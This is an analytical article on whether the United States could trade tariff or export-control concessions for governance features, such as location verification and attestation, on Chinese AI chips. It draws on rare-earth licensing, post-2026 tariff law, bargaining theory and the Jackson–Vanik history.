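# Linking AI chip governance to US–China bargains over rare earths and tariffs

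## The chips, minerals and tariffs at stake

AI chip governance is the effort to control who obtains the processors that run advanced artificial intelligence and how they use them. Since 2022 the United States has pursued it mainly through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence for it. China has been the main target. A newer idea is to build some of the control into the hardware through governance features. These are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) that let an outside party check or limit how or where someone uses the chip.

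The US government can require such features on American chips, but not on the chips China now designs and makes itself. Negotiators could instead ask China to add them in return for lower tariffs or other trade concessions, as part of a wider bargain that also covers rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Political scientists call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one issue conditional on agreement on another. Linkage might give the United States leverage it otherwise lacks, but it might also leave chip governance vulnerable to disputes over magnets and soybeans. Much depends on what each side can offer and how easily it can grant or withdraw it.

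### AI chips and governance features

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, while an accelerator performs thousands of similar operations at once, with very fast memory beside it to supply it with data. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of these chips or more, linked in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them, and its H200 and newer Blackwell generation come up often in the US–China dispute. The best-known Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, and Cambricon and several smaller firms sell others.

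Location verification gives evidence of roughly where a chip is. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China, which is some 2,000 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area further. A cheat can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little because the network may be congested. The method fails if someone extracts the key and signs with it elsewhere, and a chip that its owner keeps offline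 sends no reply.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its firmware or the software it runs. The manufacturer gives each chip a key and issues a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the code. An outside party sends the chip a random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprint. The outside party checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. Location verification depends on attestation, because a timed reply is poor evidence if the owner has rewritten the firmware that produces it. Attestation in turn depends on trusting the manufacturer. For an Ascend chip, Huawei would issue the certificates, and an American inspector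 would have to trust Huawei's records or find another way to check them.

### Why Chinese chips need Chinese consent

US export law gives the Commerce Department authority over goods that leave the United States, American goods wherever they later go, and some foreign goods made with American technology. Because the department may refuse a licence, it may also attach conditions to one. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would turn such a condition into a general rule. The House committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers listed chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for detecting diversion. The department would choose the mechanism, such as timed signals or periodic inspections.

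It is disputed whether the signals would work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has said that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia, which is a member of the association, put nothing in writing.

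None of this applies to chips that Chinese firms design, Chinese factories make and Chinese data centres install. No export takes place, so there is no licence to attach conditions to. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could still breach US export controls, reasoning that American technology had probably gone into their design or manufacture. On that basis it can threaten users and suppliers with penalties, but it cannot order Huawei to change a circuit or hand over the fingerprints of its firmware. Only the Chinese government can do that, and Chinese officials, who have voiced fears of backdoors in American chips, have no evident reason to do so without getting something in return.

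Location verification would also serve a different purpose on a Chinese chip. For an H200 licensed to a data centre in Malaysia, it shows whether the chip has been moved somewhere it is not allowed to be. An Ascend chip in Shenzhen is not restricted in that way, so its location would matter to the United States only as part of a larger arrangement, such as a count of China's big computing clusters, a limit on what they may train, or a promise about where Huawei exports its chips. An American negotiator who asks for location verification on Chinese chips is therefore asking for the start of an inspection system, and China is likely to want larger concessions in return.

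### Rare earths and the export licence

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements: the fifteen lanthanides, scandium and yttrium. Most are not especially scarce, but they occur thinly spread and mixed together, and are so chemically similar that separating them can take hundreds of rounds of extraction. Their most important use is in permanent magnets. An alloy of neodymium, iron and boron makes the strongest magnets in wide commercial use, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetic when hot. These magnets go into wind turbines, hard drives, the motors of electric cars and industrial robots, and the actuators that steer missiles. They make up a small part of a car's cost, but a plant that runs out of them cannot finish its cars.

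China's share of the rare earth supply chain rises at each stage. The International Energy Agency put its share in 2024 at about 60 percent of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91 percent of their separation and refining, and 94 percent of the manufacture of sintered magnets, the high-performance kind. Two decades earlier, China made about half of these magnets. The US Geological Survey, which counts all rare earths by weight and not only those used in magnets, estimated that China mined 270,000 tonnes of a world total of 390,000 in 2024, or 69 percent, against 45,000 tonnes in the United States. A new mine outside China does little by itself to reduce dependence on China, since the ore may still have to go there for refining.

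Export licensing lets a government use this position by degrees. The exporter applies to China's Ministry of Commerce and names the buyer and the intended use. The ministry has 45 working days to decide. It can ask for more documents, approve part of the quantity, or clear one customer and leave a competitor waiting. A factory with a few weeks' stock of magnets may have to stop its line while its suppliers' applications are still under review, so the ministry can cause a shortage without refusing a licence and deny that it has cut anyone off. Officials can also speed up approvals again within days, without repealing a rule. They also learn from the applications who depends on which material.

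China's trade position helps explain why it uses export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026), China sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys. It therefore has fewer imports on which to raise duties and has turned to other measures, including export controls on key inputs. In April 2025 it responded to new US tariffs partly by requiring licences for rare-earth exports. It announced much broader rules that October, then suspended them under a truce, a time-limited arrangement that lowers or suspends tariffs and export controls without settling the underlying disputes. On 9 November 2026 China extended its waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

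China controls rare earth exports by licence, and the US Commerce Department controls advanced chip exports the same way. Each time either government uses these controls, it weakens its own position by giving the other side, and third countries, a reason to pay for their own refineries or chip factories. Those take years to build, so both governments have leverage for now, but neither can count on it indefinitely.

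### Tariffs after the Supreme Court ruling

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and a president can set tariffs only under a statute that delegates that power. Four such statutes matter for tariffs on Chinese goods.

| Statute | Grounds | Limits | Use against China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | A declared national emergency | No tariffs at all, since the 2026 ruling | None since February 2026 |
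| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Serious balance-of-payments problems | 15 percent, for 150 days unless Congress extends it | 10 percent global tariff, expired in July 2026 |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | A finding that imports threaten national security | No fixed ceiling or end date | Duties by sector, such as 50 percent on steel and aluminium and 25 to 100 percent on drones |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | A finding of unfair trade practices, after an investigation | Lapses after four years unless US industry asks to keep it | 7.5 to 25 percent on many goods since the first Trump term, more on some; 12.5 percent since July 2026 |

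In 2025 President Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) because it let him raise tariffs quickly. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and set the new rates by executive order. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 39 percent in March 2025 to 164 percent in April, and China's on American goods from 21 to 146 percent. By May the two sides had cut these rates to 49 and 31 percent, respectively.

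On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ended this use of the statute by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The majority held that the power to "regulate" imports, which IEEPA confers, does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The Congressional Research Service's overview describes the tariffs as "unconstitutional", but the Court ruled on what the statute authorises, so Congress could still pass a law granting the power. The ruling did not affect chip controls, because they rest on separate export legislation.

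The administration has been rebuilding the tariffs ever since. It first used Section 122, whose 150-day limit expired on 24 July (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). On the same day, a 12.5 percent Section 301 duty took effect on the ground that China fails to block imports made with forced labour. China Briefing's *US-China Tariff Rates 2025* puts the net increase at 2.5 points. Small businesses sued within hours of the announcement, according to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, and the Court of International Trade was due to hear argument at the end of September.

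The average US tariff rate changed little. It was about 39 percent in November 2025, 34 percent after the ruling and 36.5 percent in July 2026, while China's stayed at 31 percent. These rough figures don't account for exemptions or sector-specific duties. China still imposes a 10 percent additional tariff on American goods and has suspended a further 24 percent until January, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026).

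The ruling changed how quickly the president can impose tariffs more than it changed their level. Under IEEPA, he could multiply tariffs within days of a dispute and drop them as quickly. A new Section 301 duty requires an investigation, a finding and a period for public comment. The latest investigation, into "excess capacity" (the charge that state support leads factories to produce more than markets can absorb), took eight months to reach a proposal, which the US Trade Representative published on 25 November 2026. Chinese goods would face an additional duty of 20 percent, or 40 percent if the truce unravels, on top of first-term duties of roughly 25 percent, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). In ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026), a senior official instead said the rate would double if China does not abide by the truce.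 Under that wording, the US government would presumably judge compliance.

The proposal already links tariffs to other issues. The duty is meant to address Chinese factories' capacity, which is the same whether or not the truce holds, yet the rate would double to 40 percent if the truce failed. The truce covers minerals and port fees as well as tariffs. The administration is therefore evidently willing to tie a Section 301 rate to Chinese conduct that the investigation never examined, and it could in principle make the rate depend on a commitment on chips in the same way. However, the truce expires on 10 January and the public hearing is on 25 January, so the 40 percent rate could not take effect on the day the truce lapsed.

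Tariff cuts are also slow to take effect. In September the two governments agreed to cut duties on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Two months later, China's commerce ministry was still urging the United States to finish its internal procedures so the cuts could start, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

### Access, controls and features

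A trade deal could include access to American chips, changes to the export controls themselves, or governance features. Reporters often group these together as "chips", but the three differ in who gives something up and how easily that party can take it back.

Access means permission to buy particular products. The United States grants it one licence at a time and can stop future shipments, but it cannot recall chips already delivered. It currently allows H200 sales to China case by case and withholds Blackwell. Congress may soon narrow the president's room to bargain by banning some chip sales outright. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell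 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The controls are the rules that determine which sales need a licence, and relaxing them affects much more trade than approving a single sale. One example is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. In September 2025 the Commerce Department, which maintains the list, issued the Affiliates Rule, extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The US government suspended the rule that autumn as part of the truce. Such a suspension affects thousands of firms and many goods besides chips, and the department can reverse it by publishing a notice.

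Adding governance features to Chinese chips would be a concession by China. It would have to instruct its chipmakers, wait for new designs or at least new firmware, and then let outsiders query the chips for years. The United States could offer concessions on access and controls in return, but the features would arrive more slowly than almost anything it could offer. For American chips sold to China, the United States can require governance features on its own as a condition of sale, and China can only choose whether to buy.

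No US–China deal made public by early December 2026 includes such chip features. The 2025 truces covered tariffs, minerals and export controls. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists the outcomes of the 2026 Beijing and Washington summits as new trade and investment bodies, the $30 billion tariff framework, better communication on AI-related risks and the extension of the truce. The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the November meeting in Shenzhen added an agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, shortly after the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports. Chip features are most likely to come up in talks about AI risk, but an agreement to talk does not oblige either country to build anything into a chip. Trump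 and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce expires.

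## How linking issues changes a negotiation

China is unlikely to add governance features to its chips, or the United States to cut tariffs, without getting something in return, but an exchange could suit both governments. Scholars of bargaining have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, and in their models, linking issues has two benefits. It can make a deal attractive to both sides, because each gives up something it values less than what it receives. It can also give both sides more reason to keep the deal, because a government that breaks one promise may lose several benefits at once. This second benefit comes with hostage risk, which is the risk that a linked commitment will lapse because of a dispute over something else.

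### Making a deal worth signing

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, treated linkage as a form of trade. They wrote that most of the prominent linkage proposals of their day seemed to come from countries trying to extend their dominance on one issue to others. They added a second rationale, that when countries care about different things, a package can leave all of them better off where separate agreements would fail.

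Suppose that governance features on Chinese chips would benefit the United States by 4 and hurt China by 3, through exposure to foreign inspection and delays for its chipmakers. A tariff cut would hurt the United States by 2 and benefit China by 4. These numbers are invented, their units are arbitrary, and zero means no deal.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Features alone | +4 | −3 |
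| Tariff cut alone | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +1 |

China would reject the features on their own and the United States would reject the tariff cut on its own, but both prefer the package to no deal. Cash could replace the tariff cut, but governments rarely pay each other openly for regulatory concessions, so they look for something else that one side can easily give up and the other values. If China's loss from the features were 5 instead of 3, this tariff cut would not be enough to get China to accept them.

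The table compares the package with no deal at all, which may not be China's real alternative. Suppose China can offer faster rare-earth licences for the same tariff cut, and that granting them loses China 1 and gains the United States 3. Counting the tariff cut, China comes out 3 ahead and the United States 1 ahead. China prefers this to the features package, which gives it only 1. The United States prefers the features package, which gives it 2, but can get it only by turning down the licences and convincing China that it will keep turning them down. That is hard to do while American car plants are running short of magnets. Once the United States has traded the tariff cut for licences, China would again only lose by accepting the features. American negotiators would then need another concession that China values at more than 3 and that loses the United States less than 4.

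The United States could ask for both the features and the licences in return for the one tariff cut. It would then gain 5 and China nothing, so China would have no reason to sign. If China lost 4 from the features, the combined demand would leave it worse off by 1 and sink a licences-for-tariffs deal that both governments wanted. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, used various international cases to sort out these effects. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or produce a one-sided gain for whoever has the power to insist.

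Leverage is the ability to change another party's choice by offering or withholding something it values. On these numbers, a tariff cut gives the United States leverage over Chinese chips only as long as China cannot get the same cut by making a concession that matters less to it, and China has several such concessions to offer.

Packages are also harder to negotiate. Sebenius lists unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, the habits of organisations and the amount of information that negotiators need. Tollison and Willett had a similar worry about linkage among many parties, as Vaaßen notes in a review of this literature. Two governments avoid the worst of that, but the officials who set American tariffs are not the ones who understand attestation, and the same is probably true in Beijing. Chip features would also arrive long after most of the concessions given for them,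 so the party that delivers first has to trust the other to deliver later. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of how states reach consensus in bodies such as the European Union, identifies implementation and enforcement as the weak points of trades that run across separate agreements.

### Offers, threats and what they reveal

The United States could ask for chip features while offering to lower an existing tariff, or while threatening to impose a new one. Either way, Chinese exporters face lower tariffs if China agrees than if it refuses, so China's incentive to agree looks much the same. The two approaches differ in what happens if China refuses. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane warned in their 1985 essay *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* that linkage does not always promote agreement, and explained why using a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Oye. In "backscratching", a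 government offers to refrain, in return for something, from an action it would otherwise take in its own interest. If the other side refuses, it goes ahead with the action. In "blackmail", the government threatens an action that would also hurt itself, so if the other side refuses, it must either accept that harm or back down.

If the United States already has a tariff protecting its steelworkers, it can offer to lower the tariff in return for chip features and lose nothing if China declines. A new tariff announced only to win those features would raise prices for American buyers and invite retaliation, so China has some reason to doubt that it would last. Even a successful threat can do damage, because it teaches the winner to threaten again and gives the loser a reason to acquire threats of its own, such as a licensing system for magnets. In practice, the line between an offer and a threat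 is blurred. For example, the proposed American duty would double if the truce collapsed. An American official can describe the lower rate as a reward for good conduct, and a Chinese official can describe the higher one as a threat.

Even a friendly offer to link issues may backfire because of what it reveals, as James Morrow explained in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (1992). In a crisis, neither government knows how much the other would endure to get its way. A government that offers a concession on one issue to win agreement on another shows that it would rather give something up than hold out. Its rival may conclude that it is weak and ask for more. A determined government can foresee this and may avoid proposing a swap that would have benefited both sides.

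An American offer of tariff relief in exchange for chip features could make the United States look desperate. Chinese officials might infer that export controls are failing to hold back Chinese chipmakers, since otherwise the United States would have little need to inspect their products. They might also infer that tariffs are hurting American consumers and that the relief will come anyway if they wait. The problem is smaller if the two governments are already trading concessions across many issues, as they have been since 2025, because one more offer is then weaker evidence that either side is desperate.

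Adversaries can nonetheless gain from linkage. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) models two rivals who are each unsure about the other. A side that makes a threat must later decide whether to go through with a damaging conflict. Trager notes earlier findings that linkage can sometimes widen the bargaining space enough for rivals to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. The setting Trager models is closer to US–China relations than a market in which buyers and sellers know their own prices and can walk away without loss.

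### Making a deal worth keeping

No court can compel the United States or China to honour a promise about chips, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. Each government must expect to do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Game theorists study such agreements with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before.

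Let *v* be the value of a deal to a government each year, *g* the one-time gain from breaking it, and *d* the weight the government puts on next year relative to this one. If *d* is 0.8, a benefit due next year counts for 80 percent of the same benefit today, and one due the year after counts for 64 percent. Suppose the other side responds to a breach by ending the deal for good. A government that breaks the deal then loses *v* in every later year, and the total loss, weighted by *d*, is *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + ..., or *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*). It will keep the deal if *g* is no larger than that sum. When *d* is 0.8, the sum is 4*v*, so the government will keep the deal as long as the gain from breaking it is no more than four times the deal's yearly value.

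The next example has two promises and new numbers. The trade promise is worth 3 a year to China, and China could gain 6 by breaking it. The chip promise is reciprocal and gives each government some reassurance about the other's computing clusters. It is worth only 1 a year to China, and China would gain 8 by breaking it, for instance by hiding a large data centre. The last two columns of the table show what China would lose by cheating, with and without an outside risk.

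| Promise | Yearly value | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating, no outside risk (factor 4) | Loss from cheating, 10% yearly risk (factor 2.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 3 | 6 | 12: holds | 7.7: holds |
| Features alone | 1 | 8 | 4: fails | 2.6: fails |
| Both, as one deal | 4 | 14 | 16: holds | 10.3: fails |

Without outside risk, the trade promise holds with 6 to spare and the chip promise falls short by 4. If the two governments agree that a breach of either promise ends both, the surplus covers the shortfall and the combined deal holds. Pooling works only if at least one promise has a surplus. The idea comes from research on cartels. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that firms that meet in several markets can use the fear of losing an easy cartel to sustain a difficult one. They also showed that meeting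 in several identical markets makes no difference, because the temptation to cheat grows exactly as fast as the punishment.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, by Spagnolo, extends the argument to governments and describes linkage as a way to reallocate "slack enforcement power". The effect is stronger if the issues are substitutes, meaning that a government that loses one benefit can fall back on the other, because losing both at once then hurts more than the sum of losing each alone. If the issues are complements, losing one already makes the other less valuable, and linkage weakens enforcement. Spagnolo argues that governments may then do better to hand the issues to separate agencies.

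Linkage supports the chip promise with strength taken from the trade promise. In the example, China had a margin of 6 on trade alone but has a margin of 2 on the combined deal. If the gain from hiding a data centre were 11 instead of 8, the total temptation would be 17 against a loss of 16, and China would gain more than it lost by breaking both promises. Nuno Limão studied linking trade to policies with cross-border effects and found that when the two policies are independent, linkage promotes cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Carraro and Marchiori describe a similar trade-off among many countries in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*. Tying a public good to a second issue may lead more countries to cooperate on the public good but fewer to cooperate on the second issue.

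The table's last column adds hostage risk, assumed here to be a 10 percent chance each year that an unrelated quarrel, such as one over Taiwan or a seized ship, will end the deal whatever China does about chips. A benefit due next year then counts for 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, of its value today, and the factor falls from 4 to about 2.57. The combined deal fails because China would gain 14 by cheating and lose only 10.3. China has less reason to comply when it may lose the reward anyway. The trade promise alone still holds at the same risk.

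The combined deal's margin determines how much outside risk it can bear. In this example, the deal fails once the yearly risk passes about 3 percent, while trade alone survives up to about 17 percent. China's latest extension of its side of the truce runs for only two months, so a yearly risk of 10 percent is not an especially pessimistic assumption. The exchange example has the same weakness if its numbers recur every year. China gains 1 a year from the features-for-tariffs package and could save 3 by quietly dropping the features for a year. Its future gains exceed that saving at a factor of 4 but not at 2.57, so it would comply in the first case and cheat in the second.

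### Detection and the will to punish

The enforcement model assumes that the other side notices every breach. Importers complain about cheating on trade, so it is easy to see, but cheating on chip features may be harder to detect because owners can keep chips offline or alter their firmware. Linking the issues increases the penalty for cheating but not the chance of detection. In the example, China gains 8 by hiding a data centre and loses 16 if the combined deal ends, so it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 50% each year.

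False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a government ended the whole bargain every time a compliant chip replied late, the bargain would not last.

A side tempted to cheat must also believe that the other side will carry out the punishment. In the simple exchange of features for a tariff cut, the threat is credible because if China drops the features, the United States loses 2 from the tariff cut, gets nothing in return, and has every reason to end the deal. But suppose the deal also includes rare-earth licences worth 3 to the United States. If China drops the features but keeps issuing licences, the United States is still 1 ahead and would lose the magnets by ending the deal. It would be tempted to complain but continue, and China could predict this. Widening the package therefore gives China more to lose but makes the United States less willing to end the deal.

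Governments usually resume negotiations after a deal collapses, whereas the model assumes that cheating ends the deal forever. If China expects a new deal within a year or two, it loses less by cheating than the model implies. The model also treats each country as a single player with steady preferences. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) extended it to domestic bargains and showed that promises at home and abroad can reinforce each other, because breaking one may trigger the collapse of the other. This link can also spread a breakdown from domestic politics to the international deal. If a president promises Beijing access to certain chips and Congress then bans their sale, as it may soon do with Blackwell, China could treat the ban as a breach by the United States and stop honouring its own commitments.

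### One agreement or several

Governments mostly do not link issues, although pooling them could turn a weak promise into a strong one. Giovanni Maggi, who reviewed the theory in 2016, attributed this mainly to the cost of negotiating. In *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019) offer another explanation, that governments do not know how their agreements will turn out.

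In their model, two countries agree to cooperate on two issues. Each later learns privately whether each issue has turned out well or badly for it, and may then leave. With separate agreements, which they call ringfencing, a country can leave one and keep the other. With a linked agreement, it must keep both issues or leave both. Their example is Brexit, where Britain would arguably have liked to keep free trade in goods with the European Union while dropping the free movement of workers. Linkage can keep a country cooperating on an issue that has gone badly if its gains on the other outweigh the loss, but it can also end cooperation on an issue that was going well.

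Which effect is larger depends on the odds. Let *q* be the chance that an issue turns out well for a country, *G* its gain in that case, and *L* its loss otherwise. For two issues with the same stakes, they find that linkage beats separate agreements only if *G* is more than (2 − *q*)/*q* times *L*. If *q* is 80 percent, the gain must exceed one and a half times the loss. If the odds are even, it must exceed three times the loss, although a separate agreement is worthwhile on average as soon as the gain exceeds the loss. Linking two issues is therefore a mistake in a wide range of cases where both deserve an agreement.

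Long and colleagues also find that linkage works best when the two issues are about equally likely to succeed. Linking a likely success to a likely failure puts the success at risk. This is discouraging for chip governance features, because the truce on tariffs and minerals has lasted, through renewals, since 2025, while no government has yet persuaded another to put such features in its own chips. Their calculation also assumes that the two issues fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the researchers note, linkage becomes even less attractive, and a serious US–China crisis would probably harm cooperation on trade and chips at the same time.

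However, Long and colleagues assume that each issue could support an agreement of its own. That is untrue in the exchange example, because China would never agree to chip features alone. The features therefore have to be linked to some concession that China wants. Their argument still applies to anything else negotiators put in the same agreement. A tariff cut given in exchange for chip features need not also depend on magnet licences or soybean purchases.

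### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

The effects of linkage are hard to test because failed negotiations leave few traces. A researcher who looks only at signed treaties can count those that link issues but cannot tell whether linkage helped, since some linked offers may have failed. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on European alliance negotiations that failed between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with an existing database of alliances that formed. Poast then used matching, which pairs negotiations in which someone offered trade concessions with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did, and compares how often each group reached agreement. In Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, an offer to add an economic dimension raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points.

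That is a large effect, but it may be somewhat overstated, because historians are more likely to record a trade offer that led to a treaty than one that led nowhere. Trade offers did not help from 1815 to 1859, when governments had less reason to value trade concessions, although the sample for those years is small. This fits the theory of exchange, in which a concession works only if the other side wants it.

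The finding applies only in part to the United States and China. Countries negotiating an alliance usually share an enemy and want each other to be strong, so a trade concession tips a decision that both were already inclined to make. The United States and China are each other's main rival, and the United States would want to see inside an industry that China is building to reduce its dependence on the United States. Trade concessions may still matter, but they would have to overcome a conflict of interest that allies do not have.

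In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) studied whether linked promises last by looking at the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two countries that are or recently were at war. Poast calls this a hard case because other states hesitate to commit themselves to such exposed partners. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances. Third parties also attacked them less, and their allies opportunistically broke the terms less often. This fits the idea that trade can strengthen a weaker promise. But states may instead add trade provisions to alliances they already mean to keep, in which case the provisions are a sign of commitment, not its cause. The promises studied were also between allies, whereas the United States and China are rivals.

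Farm trade is a closer comparison in one respect, because it pits governments against each other over domestic policies that each would like to keep. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) examines 267 cases from American attempts between 1970 and 1999 to open farm markets, 153 with Japan and 114 with the European Union. Most concerned a single product, such as beef or nuts. Davis classed each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation and scored the strength of linkage to industrial issues from zero to three. Davis used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of each outcome changed with linkage, holding other factors, such as economic growth, at their averages.

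Moving from no linkage to strong linkage raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the EU. The strongest American threats raised it by 38 points in Japan and had no statistically significant effect in the EU. Threats against Japan also worked better when its ruling party was stronger. Faced with a specific threat, a ruling party with 40 percent of lower-house seats had a 15 percent chance of making a major concession, compared with 74 percent for one with 60 percent of the seats. Linkage worked about equally well whatever the party's strength. Davis argues that a package gives exporters a reason to lobby against farmers and lets politicians present a painful concession as part of a larger gain, whereas giving in to a threat looks like surrender. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), the published version of the research,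 uses case studies to trace how linkage changed the lobbying.

These are the best available numbers on linkage as a way to change another country's domestic policy, but they depend heavily on one negotiation. Davis gave the top score for linkage to the Uruguay Round, the global trade talks of 1986 to 1994, and to legal disputes that covered farming and industry together. About 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones came from the Uruguay Round. The products in those cases all share the round's other unusual features, including its length and its more than one hundred participants, so they are not really separate tests.

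The linkage in the Uruguay Round was also unusually hard to escape because governments had agreed at the start to treat all subjects as a single undertaking. In 1990 Latin American countries walked out of a meeting in Brussels and refused to negotiate on anything until they received a serious offer on agriculture. The following year the head of the trade organisation put every subject into one draft text. Japan's main business federation endorsed the draft, and Japan ended its ban on rice imports. By contrast, in a 1998 Pacific trade forum where members could accept or decline each part, Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

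US–China talks are more like the Pacific forum. Davis gave bilateral talks that covered several sectors without a formal rule binding them together a score of one, the lowest that counts as linkage, because partners can always settle the easy parts and leave the rest. Domestic pressure for a deal may also be weaker. Chinese exporters hurt by American tariffs cannot campaign for chip inspections as openly as Japanese manufacturers campaigned for rice imports, and they would have to persuade officials responsible for national security rather than politicians who depend on farm votes. China's leaders face no competitive election, but they still have reasons to avoid appearing to give in to foreign pressure, and a package would give them gains to cite in return.

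All of these studies have a selection problem, because governments choose when to link issues. President Nixon won restraints on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. He faced similar pressure from the American textile industry over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, and had similar leverage, but refused to use it. If leaders mostly attempt linkage where they expect it to work, its past success rate will be higher than its chance of success in a case where they have not tried it. The United States and China have so far not tried it with features on Chinese chips.

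## Trade, emigration and arms control between the US and the Soviet Union, 1972–1980

In the 1970s the United States tried to use trade to change how the Soviet Union treated citizens who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews. This demand resembles a request for governance features on Chinese chips because it concerned something the other government considered an internal matter. The two countries were also negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons, and President Carter tried to keep those talks separate from their other disputes.

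### Kissinger's policy and the 1972 bargain

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and later also secretary of state, made linkage an explicit policy in 1969. Progress on matters the Soviets cared about, such as trade, would depend on their restraint elsewhere, for example in the Middle East. In a briefing paper for President Ford, included in the White House's *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Presidential Exchanges* (1974), he described a mixture of incentives, "such as benefits from trade", and possible penalties for aggression.

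The 1972 trade agreement was one of the incentives. The Soviet Union wanted most-favoured-nation status, the ordinary tariff rates that the United States gave most of its trading partners. It also wanted loans from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that lends foreigners money to buy American goods. In return, it agreed to repay debts for American supplies in the Second World War. Kissinger wanted the debts settled, but he mainly wanted Soviet leaders to have something to lose if relations soured.

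He could not deliver the tariff rates himself because only Congress could grant them, which gave Congress a chance to add its own condition. Kissinger later told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that he had never mentioned Jewish emigration when they made the bargain, according to the White House's *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974).

### The exit tax and the amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging emigrants for the higher education they had received from the state. Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?* quoted an official as saying, "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel." Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the trade bill. It would deny ordinary tariff rates, government credits and new commercial agreements to any communist country that refused its citizens the right to emigrate or charged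 them more than a nominal tax for leaving.

The threat worked quickly against the tax. In the spring of 1973 the Soviet government told Nixon privately that it had stopped collecting the tax and that this exemption had no time limit. It did not repeal the decree, which it said allowed exemptions. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a State Department account based on a White House tape, records Kissinger telling American Jewish leaders that this was a "face-saving formula" and that the administration had already used the tariff legislation effectively to get rid of the tax. Nixon warned that passing the amendment would make the Soviets "back down before the whole world".

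Congress kept up the pressure. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nixon Badly Misled on Soviet Suspension of Ransom Tax* reported 276 sponsors in the House, well over half its members, and no sign of defections. The sponsors had a reasonable case, since ending the tax only restored the rules of July 1972, under which officials could still refuse people permission to leave.

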